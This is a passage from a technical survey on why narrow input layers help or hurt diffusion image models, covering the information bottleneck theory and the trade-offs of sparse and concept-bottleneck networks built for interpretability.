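The trained noise predictor is almost as good as the theory allows, but it is still useless. Guessing 0 for every colour value would give an error of at most 1.

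If the missing noise is the problem, supplying it another way should solve it. The noise equals (y − x)/σ, so one can add y/σ to the network's output and leave the network to produce only −x/σ, the rescaled image. Kang and colleagues call this exact preconditioning. They also tested an older method, EDM, which adds a share of y, 0.25/(σ² + 0.25), to an estimate of the image. This share is large when there is little noise and almost zero when there is a lot.

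| Prediction target | FID |
|---|---|
| Noise | 412.11 |
| Velocity | 177.20 |
| Image, with EDM's share of the input added | 52.28 |
| Noise, with exact preconditioning | 9.15 |
| Image | 9.13 |

EDM's intermediate result also fits the theory. At σ = 1 the share is 0.2, so a fifth of the noise along the blocked directions ends up in the image and the network can't remove it. That sets a minimum error of 0.033. The measured error was 0.047, about three times the error of image prediction. In another test, the network learned how much of the input to add. Its FID was between 9.56 and 15.13, depending on the starting value, and at moderate and high noise it learned almost exactly the theoretical amount. Each figure comes from a single training run and 10,000 images, but the difference between 412 and 9 is too large to be chance.

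*Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* derives the same minimum and extends it to velocity prediction. Converting a predicted velocity into an image multiplies the squared error by (1 − t)², compared with σ² for predicted noise. At t = 0.2 these factors are 0.64 and 16, so the minimum per patch is about 410 for velocity and 10,240 for noise. This may be why velocity prediction fails less badly than noise prediction.

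The paper also tests the minimum in 444 small training runs with artificial data of 2 or 8 dimensions, embedded in spaces of 16 to 128 dimensions. For noise prediction, the error along the blocked directions was always within about 1% of the theoretical value. For image prediction, the error was between 11.4 and 12.5 when the bottleneck was at least as wide as the data, and between 15.9 and 17.1 when it was narrower. Extra width beyond that of the data neither helped nor hurt. These results explain why a narrow layer ruins noise prediction but not image prediction. They show no benefit from narrowing.

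### Why images survive the narrowing

According to the theory, image prediction can work through a narrow layer only if the layer passes on the right directions. In one case with the artificial data, a layer with fixed random directions had an error of 24.9, compared with 11.4 for a trained layer.

We can calculate how much error blocking a direction adds. Suppose that the images vary along the direction with variance λ and that the noise has variance σ². The best linear estimate multiplies the noisy value's deviation from the average by λ/(λ + σ²), and its expected squared error is λσ²/(λ + σ²). If the layer blocks the direction, the best estimate is the average, and the expected squared error is λ.

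| Variance in the images | Variance of the noise | Error if the layer passes the direction | Error if the layer blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |

Blocking a weak direction does almost no harm while the noise is much stronger than the signal. It does more harm once most of the noise has gone and the fine detail can be distinguished.

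Patches of photographs vary little in most directions. Liang, Kou and colleagues found in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) that 8 of the 768 directions account for 90% of the variance in ImageNet patches. A photograph of a mountain rebuilt from those eight directions kept the mountain's shape, and adding more directions restored the texture. Velocity contains noise, which varies equally in all directions, so it takes 668 directions to account for 90% of its variance.

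Liang and colleagues tested whether this concentration matters by whitening the patches, which rescales the directions until all have the same variance. Whitening is reversible, so it loses no information, and if the original images lie on a low-dimensional surface, so do the whitened ones. Yet the FID of image prediction rose from 10.19 to 132.95, nearly as bad as the 139.83 of velocity prediction on ordinary pixels. Li and He's explanation, that images lie on a low-dimensional surface, is therefore too general, because image prediction seems to need variance concentrated in a few straight directions. Whitening probably also changes the training goal, since an error in faint texture now counts as much as an error in a patch's overall brightness, and this may cause part of the damage. The test also changed the data rather than the width of a layer.

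Liang and colleagues then measured how strongly the input layer passes on each direction. If the layer treated all directions equally, any 64 of them would receive 8.3% of its total strength. With image prediction, the 64 strongest directions received 61.5% and the 64 weakest received 0.04%. With velocity prediction, the figures were 10.0% and 7.0%. Image prediction therefore makes the input layer filter out directions that contain mostly noise.

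*What kills v-prediction?* finds the same filter in a layer with no bottleneck. The paper measures a matrix's effective rank, which counts directions in proportion to how strongly the matrix passes them. A matrix has an effective rank of 2 if it passes two directions equally, and 1.4 if it passes them with 90% and 10% of its strength. During training, the effective rank of a 768-wide input layer fell to about 280 with image prediction, while the layer kept using a much broader range of directions with velocity prediction.

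The filter account explains well why a bottleneck does so little harm, since a full-width layer learns to discard much of its input anyway. But that also makes it unclear what a bottleneck could add.

### Evidence that narrowing helps

*What kills v-prediction?* has the best evidence of a benefit. In one experiment, the researchers removed the weaker directions from both the photographs and the noise before training, and left the network unchanged. They then generated images without guidance and compared them with real photographs.

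| Directions kept per patch | FID, image prediction | FID, velocity prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 35.01 | 33.99 |
| 256 | 39.58 | 38.75 |
| 384 | 40.83 | 47.41 |
| 768 (all) | 40.39 | 149.07 |

With only 128 directions, the model can't generate the faintest detail, yet its FID is 13% better than that of a model trained on complete images. At this length of training, including the weak directions did more harm than good, even for image prediction.

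The other experiment, mentioned in the previous section, kept the data complete and narrowed only the transformer's input layer in a velocity predictor whose small decoder receives the noisy patch separately. FID fell from 30.45 at a width of 768 to 29.70 at 384, 29.63 at 256 and 27.97 at 128. The 768-wide version also used two matrices in a row, so splitting one matrix into two can't explain the improvement. Li and He didn't rule out that explanation, because they compared their two-matrix bottlenecks with a single full matrix.

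Measurements by Kang and colleagues suggest that the narrower network does not remove noise more accurately. They trained image predictors with and without the bottleneck in separate experiments and tested both on the same photographs with the same noise. The table gives the squared error per colour value.

| t | σ | Full-width input layer | Bottleneck of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.1102 | 0.1102 |
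| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0154 | 0.0157 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0022 | 0.0040 |

The bottleneck makes no difference when the noise is strong and nearly doubles the error when the image is almost clean, as the calculation for weak directions suggests. It doesn't reduce the error at any of these noise levels. We can't compare the two models' FIDs, because Kang and colleagues used guidance for only one of them. But if narrowing improved FID here as it did elsewhere, it must have done so without reducing the quantity that training minimises.

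### A limit on what narrow networks can generate

Narrowing also imposes a limit that training can't remove. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) considers networks that reduce the noisy image to h numbers and compute the clean image from those numbers alone. The possible outputs of such a network form a surface of at most h dimensions. In the last steps of generation, as the noise vanishes, the output becomes the finished image, so all the generated images lie on that surface. If the real images don't, the model can't reproduce their distribution.

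In a small demonstration, they trained a network with a one-dimensional bottleneck on points scattered around three centres in a plane, and the points it generated fell on a curve. They also worked out exactly what a purely linear network would generate. It keeps the h directions with the largest variance and loses the rest, which is the simplest form of the filter account. Linear networks of width 100 trained on photographs of faces kept the overall shapes and colours but lost edges and fine detail. At width 10, the loss was greater.

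JiT's bottleneck applies to each patch separately. With 256 patches and a width of 128, the transformer receives 32,768 numbers per image, one sixth of the 196,608 in the original image. An ideal sampling procedure would therefore generate images on a surface of at most 32,768 dimensions. *What kills v-prediction?* shows that, along each discarded direction, the finished image takes the average value for images that match it in the retained directions. For example, if a lawn's broad pattern is compatible with many arrangements of fine grass, the model always draws the average of those arrangements.

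Strictly speaking, real photographs almost certainly violate the condition, because camera sensors add a little random noise to every pixel. This hardly matters if the missing variation is too faint for a viewer to see or to noticeably affect FID. The theorem is therefore consistent with the observed gains, but it implies that a bottleneck can improve the score only by losing some real variety.

### Why the gain must come from training

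A full-width JiT can compute exactly the same function as any narrow one if its input matrix equals the product of the narrow layer's two matrices. The best full-width network is therefore at least as good as the best narrow one, and narrowing can help only by changing which network training finds. The general explanations differ on whether training with a wide layer is hindered by too little data, too little training time, or too little capacity in the network.

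**Regularisation.** On this view, a narrow layer helps by stopping the network from fitting accidental details of its training images. Levine and Weiss found some evidence for this by training multilayer perceptrons on only 1,000 photographs of faces. With 1,000 neurons per layer, the model generated copies of its training images. With 500 or 100 it did not, but its images lost detail. This evidence may not apply to Li and He's bottleneck, which removes only 0.3% of the weights, whereas narrowing whole layers removes most of them. JiT also trains on about 1.3 million photographs, and the 32,768 numbers that pass through its bottleneck are more than enough to tell them apart.

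Regularisation is a poor explanation of the result on ImageNet. It should reduce the error on new photographs, but the narrow network's error on them (in the table above) was no lower. *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics* used Imagenette, a much smaller collection, where fitting accidental details of the training images should be a bigger problem. With patches of 192 numbers, FID was 36.0 for a bottleneck of 128 and 37.1 for a layer of 256, which blocks nothing. The error on new images was 0.048 for both. The 3% difference in FID could easily be chance, though the narrower layer was slightly ahead with each of the three ways of measuring the training error. Regularisation may well matter for very small collections of images.

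A narrower layer may also help because it is easier to optimise, in which case a wide layer would eventually perform as well. The effective rank of a full-width layer falls during training, which suggests that the layer has to learn which directions to ignore. A narrow layer ignores most of them from the start. If this explanation is right, the narrow layer's advantage should be largest early in training and shrink later, and a full-width layer initialised to block the weak directions should perform just as well as a narrow one.

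Nobody seems to have tested either prediction directly. Li and He, like *What kills v-prediction?*, compared widths only after 200 epochs. *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics* trained ImageNet models with the bottleneck for 100 epochs but those without it for 600. Plocher and colleagues found a large gain while their images were still poor, which fits the idea of a head start. The previous section's experiment with a narrow internal summary of the image points the other way, because a width of 128 beat 512 after 600 epochs but apparently not after 200. That experiment concerned a different layer, though, so it isn't decisive.

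A narrower input layer may free capacity in a transformer's token vectors, which have to hold whatever the later layers need. If the input layer fills them with noise, there may be less room for describing the image. The evidence for this is strong for velocity and noise prediction. *What kills v-prediction?* used a linear function to reconstruct the noisy patch from the token vectors at each depth. With velocity prediction, the reconstruction explained about 95% of the patch's variance through much of the network. With image prediction, it became less accurate with depth, so the network was gradually discarding the noise.

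Such networks perform much better when they have more space to carry information. When Kang and colleagues removed the bottleneck from their noise predictor and widened its vectors from 768 to 896 dimensions, FID fell from 404.03 to 93.11. With 1,536 dimensions, it fell to 54.71. Widening also adds parameters, but Liang and colleagues separated the two effects by giving a velocity predictor four times as much space for passing information between layers, with almost no extra computation. The predictor no longer failed.

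An image predictor doesn't have to preserve the noise through to its output, so it should gain less from a bottleneck. It might still gain something, because its early layers receive noise that the later ones have to remove. If this account is right, the gain should shrink as the vectors get wider, because a wide network has spare capacity. Li and He published their comparison of bottleneck widths only for the smallest model, so this question is also open.

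The account does explain why a velocity predictor can benefit from a narrow input if its decoder receives the noise directly. A network with this direct route had an FID of 31.85, compared with 186.16 for a similar network without it.

### Information bottleneck theory

The best-known general theory of why discarding information might help a network predates diffusion models. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The Information Bottleneck Method*, asked how to summarise an input X in a representation T so that T is as short as possible but still predicts some quantity Y. They proposed minimising

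I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y)

where I(A;B), the mutual information, is the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B, and β sets how much prediction is worth relative to brevity. If Y is the class of a photograph and there are 1,000 classes, an ideal summary needs at most about 10 bits, however many millions of bits the photograph takes up.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that ordinary training compresses information about the inputs even without an explicit objective to do so. They tracked the mutual information between the layers of small networks and the inputs and labels, and saw two phases. The layers gained information about the labels in a short first phase, then lost information about the inputs in a much longer second phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent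 and suggested that this compression is why deep networks generalise.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) disputed each of these claims in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had measured information by sorting activations into bins, in networks that used tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1. As weights grow during training, sums such as 3 and 30 become 0.995 and 1.000 and land in the same bin, which looks like a loss of information. With ReLU these sums stay far apart, and Saxe and colleagues generally saw no compression phase in ReLU networks, although these networks generalised well. They also found compression in networks that learned from all the data at every step, where there is no randomness to cause it.

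The replies mainly concerned the measurements. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used bins that adapt to the range of the activations and also found compression without tanh, though the amount varied a lot with the starting point. Only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that in a network with no randomness, the true mutual information between input and layer is typically either infinite or constant throughout training, so the curves in this debate can't be measuring it. They argued that the curves instead show clustering, in which inputs of the same class end up close together.

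Saxe and colleagues found that when part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about that part while learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards. This applies directly to a diffusion model that predicts the image, because noise is the irrelevant part of its input. The filter in the input layer and the fading of the noisy patch with depth are both examples of this selective loss.

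However, the theory does little to explain why narrowing helps. If training discards irrelevant information on its own, it is unclear why forcing it to do so should improve the result. And if compression helps by improving generalisation, the theory predicts a lower error on new images, as the regularisation explanation does, but Kang and colleagues' measurements don't support that prediction.

### A test on simulated fluids

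The gain seems to extend beyond photographs and FID. *Target Parameterization in Diffusion Models for Nonlinear Spatiotemporal System Identification* (El Messaoudi, Khaous and Cherifi, 2026) adapts JiT to predict how a fluid flows past a cylinder. The model generates the next frame of a simulation from the last two, then uses its own output as input for the following frame. Researchers can compare the result with the true simulation point by point, so the score is a squared error.

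The choice of prediction target mattered as it did for photographs. For one of the two flows, with patches of 4 by 4 points, the best error was 0.009 when the network predicted the clean frame and 0.010 when it predicted noise or velocity. With the same number of patches of 16 by 16 points, the best errors were 0.018 for the clean frame, 9.28 for noise and 13.10 for velocity.

El Messaoudi and colleagues then put a bottleneck into the input layer. The model still worked with a width of only 4, and at some intermediate widths its error over a long simulation was lower than the full-width model's 0.025. A narrow layer can be enough for one of the flows, which sheds vortices in a regular cycle, because its state at a given speed depends on little more than the phase of the cycle. The researchers interpret the lower error as "manifold regularization", in which the layer filters out numerical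 noise and keeps the physics. This is a hypothesis, since they did not measure what the layer removed.

Their experiment suggests a mechanism that the other accounts leave out. When a model takes its own output as input, that input contains small errors that were not in its training data. A narrow layer blocks errors along the directions it discards, which could stop them from growing from frame to frame. Image generation has a similar loop, because the network's prediction at each of the 50 steps changes the noisy image it receives at the next. Kang and colleagues measured the error on freshly mixed images, where no such errors can build up, so this benefit would not appear in their figures. They say their theory doesn't cover how errors spread during sampling, and nobody has yet tested whether a bottleneck limits this spread.

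### What is still unexplained

The accounts above explain why an image predictor tolerates a narrow input layer and a noise predictor doesn't, but they don't explain the improvement of 2.5 points in *What kills v-prediction?* or of about 1 point in Li and He's experiment. The reduction in weights is too small to matter, and splitting one matrix into two did not produce the 2.5-point gain. The narrow network is also no better at removing noise from new photographs. A head start in training, more room in the early layers and smaller errors during sampling are all still possible explanations, and each could account for all of the gain or none of it.

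It is also unclear why the best width is so often 128. Eight directions account for 90% of the variance in a patch, and a full-width layer settles at an effective rank of about 280, so neither figure would have led anyone to choose 128.

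## Networks built to be easier to explain, and what that costs

Li and He narrowed a layer of their image generator and got better pictures. Other researchers constrain a network so that people can explain it, either by forcing most of the weights to be zero or by making the units of a layer stand for concepts that people have named. These constraints usually make the network perform worse or need more computation.

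### Training with almost all weights at zero

The sparse code model in which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could describe 15% of the nonzero weights came from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix contains 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2 and may keep half of its weights, 0.9 and −1.2 survive. The next step still updates the zeros, so a removed weight can return if it outgrows a surviving one. All weights may be nonzero at first, and the share that may be nonzero shrinks over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

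A neuron in a sparse model can read from only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many dimensions. To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it alone, with every other activation frozen at its average over the training data. A circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

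The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit's parts have another 41 connections to the rest of the network, which this explanation does not cover.

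Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. If each open bracket contributes 1, two of them average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. Few explanations of language models have predicted a previously unknown failure of the intact network.

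Among networks of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but made worse predictions. Making the network larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same led to both smaller circuits and better predictions, because training could choose from more possible connections and each neuron had fewer nonzero weights.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Hardware is part of the reason. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on the more flexible circuits that scattered weights require. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still calls it a challenge to keep models readable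 beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of what Kimi K3 uses for each token.

### Whether the small circuits are the network's own

*Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits for two of three tasks, with mixed results for the third. But the search for circuits also found one for a nonsensical task. The circuit for continuing a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes (neurons and similar units). When Drori changed the right answers to "is" for men and "when" for women, the search still found a circuit, of about 30 nodes, that gave these answers more than 95% of the time. A model trained on stories has no reason to contain such a mechanism, so the search can apparently create one by deleting certain parts of the model.

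In another test, the answer was a pronoun for the first of two people named in a sentence. Drori ran the search on sentences in which the two had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the answer from the first person's name or by reversing the gender of the second. The whole model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on reversal. Many of the circuits from 77 successful searches got nearly all of the same-gender sentences wrong.

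Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori also set deleted activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may give more faithful circuits. But even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes with averages. The bracket explanation is less open to this objection because its prediction held in the complete model.

### From sparse models back to dense ones

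An explanation of a sparse model would be more useful if it also applied to the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small layers called bridges that translate between their activations. They changed one dimension of the sparse model so that it signalled a single quotation mark instead of a double one, then translated the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used a dense model with only four layers.

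A trained model can also be made sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for attention, and its circuits in GPT-2 overlap with the original ones by about 40 to 50%. The method is meant to reorganise the computation, so the partial overlap isn't a failure, but an explanation of the sparse model only partly explains the original. At least before retraining, the sparse factors of Yan and colleagues stay closer to the original model because they approximate its weights directly.

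### Layers whose units have names

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose what the units will mean before training, whereas with weight sparsity those meanings emerge during training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes the design to Koh and colleagues (2020). Every training example has a class and a list of yes-or-no labels for concepts, such as "has a hooked beak" for a photograph of a bird. A concept network predicts the concepts from the input, and a classifier predicts the class from the concepts alone. Someone who sees that the network has missed the hooked beak can correct that one value and see whether the predicted species changes.

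Developers can train the classifier on the true concept labels or on the concept network's predictions. They can also train both parts together to minimise a weighted sum of their errors.

According to *CLMN* (2025), concept bottleneck models often perform worse than the same network without the concept layer, because the concepts don't capture everything useful in the input. How much worse depends on which concepts are chosen. If a gull and a sparrow have the same label for every concept, a classifier that uses only those labels can't tell them apart.

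Versions for language models are designed to avoid a handwritten list. In Text Bottleneck Models, for instance, a language model can propose the concepts in plain English. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) instead learns the concept dimensions during training, at several layers of a transformer. This removes the need for a list, but someone then has to work out what each dimension represents, as with a sparse autoencoder.

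### Leakage

A unit can have the right label and still carry information the label does not describe. Suppose a concept network has a unit for "has wings", and it outputs 0.91 for every sparrow and 0.99 for every gull. Both values round to 1, so the unit is correct for both species. But a classifier can separate them by checking whether the value is above 0.95. If someone corrects a sparrow's 0.91 to 1, the classifier will classify the sparrow as a gull.

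*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where C is the true concept label, Ĉ is the network's value for it and Y is the class. If the two species are equally common, the true label reveals nothing about the class, because both have wings, while the network's value reveals one bit. A unit can also leak information about other concepts. Some designs go further and let unrestricted information bypass the concepts on its way to the classifier. Like the shortcut in ResNet, this means that the layer only looks like a bottleneck.

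Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures it by training one classifier on the true labels and another on the network's values, and counting any advantage of the second as leakage. In the example, the first classifier would reach 50% accuracy and the second 100%.

Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would prevent the leakage in the example, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) finds that such values still leak, though less, presumably because the pattern of wrong labels can also carry information. Concept embedding models, which use richer units to try to recover lost accuracy, tend to leak more, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025). So when a concept bottleneck is as accurate as an unconstrained network, leakage may be the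 reason.

### Does a better bottleneck make weights harder to read?

| Constraint | What it limits | Output | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow input layer in an image generator | Number of dimensions | Better FID | Unknown |
| Weight sparsity | Number of nonzero weights | Worse at equal size | Much smaller circuits |
| Concept bottleneck | Meaning of each unit | Often less accurate | Named units, unless they leak |

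The individual dimensions of Li and He's narrow layer have no inherent meaning, because the layer lies between two consecutive matrices, which makes its axes arbitrary. It still makes sense to ask which pixel patterns the layer as a whole passes on.

A narrow layer might also make the rest of the network harder to explain:

1. The network has more useful features than the narrow layer has dimensions.
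2. Training stores these features in superposition instead of dropping some of them.
3. Superposition makes single weights harder to explain.
4. A narrow layer can still improve the output.
5. Therefore, the same constraint can improve a network's output and make its weights harder to explain.

The image generators support the fourth premise, and the work on interference weights supports the third. Nobody knows how many features a real network has, so the first premise is untested outside small artificial examples. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) come closest to testing the second in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained five-layer language models on children's stories and let only a few MLP neurons be active at once. A language model described each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 new texts would activate the neuron.

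| Neurons per MLP layer | Neurons active at once | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | No limit | 56.5% |
| 1,024 | No limit | 60.5% |
| 8,192 | No limit | 66.7% |
| 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Neurons in narrower dense layers were less readable, as predicted, though the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Limiting activity mattered much more than width.

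Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers with 8,192. Each neuron in the copy drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One responded to both words for body parts and expressions of time. But the copy was narrower and had no limit on activity, so the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed to this mixing. The copy also had to reproduce everything the sparse layer did, whereas a network trained on its own task can drop features it doesn't need.

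Image generators that predict the clean image seem to do that even without a bottleneck. In the toy models of superposition, networks shared dimensions only among features that were rarely present, while a property such as brightness matters in every patch. The second premise is therefore doubtful in the one setting where narrowing has clearly improved the output. Narrowing might make the later layers easier to explain, because less noise reaches them. Nobody seems to have compared how easy an image generator is to explain with and without its bottleneck.

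### Could readable networks cost nothing?

Even if the argument is right, one can reply that a network uses superposition because it is short of space. A wider or sparser network might then be readable and perform just as well once training became cheap enough. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Reducing the number of MLP neurons active at once from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. The readable model had about the same loss as a dense model with an eighth as many neurons.

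In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on larger models. A standard mixture-of-experts layer adds up the outputs of the selected experts, so they all write to the same dimensions. In the new design, each of 768 experts reads the whole vector but writes to a single dimension of its own, and 38 of them run for each token. The three models in the table do nearly the same amount of computation per token. The readability score measures how much better a description of a dimension fits that dimension than it fits other dimensions.

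| Model | Parameters | Loss | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Wide experts | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 363.7 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |

The wide experts were more readable than the dense model and had a slightly lower loss. But the standard mixture of experts had about 18% lower perplexity than the wide experts while using 3.3% more computation, so making the experts readable still meant worse predictions. The dimensions are also separated only within a layer, because attention and later layers can mix them again.

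Mankash and colleagues also used the readable dimensions to control the model. Whenever 15 of them signalled a dangerous request, the researchers added in the values that seven dimensions had taken during an earlier refusal. The model then began a refusal for 99 of 100 dangerous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. The same procedure in the dense model produced refusals for two dangerous requests and no harmless ones.

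Sparse training can also save computation. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that with limited training text, sparse language models matched dense ones while using about 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations. That work is about efficiency, so its models may not be readable. Current chips also perform a sparse model's operations much more slowly than a dense model's.

Readable models can catch up with dense ones only if sparse training becomes cheaper relative to dense training. If all training became ten times cheaper, developers could spend the savings on a larger dense model, and the readable one would still be behind. Gao and colleagues expect improvements but doubt that scattered weights can ever be as efficient as dense ones, because a chip needs extra wiring to fetch each one separately. They suggest building readable models up to the ability of GPT-3 to learn which mechanisms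 to look for in larger models. For a leading model, they propose training a sparse counterpart only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception.
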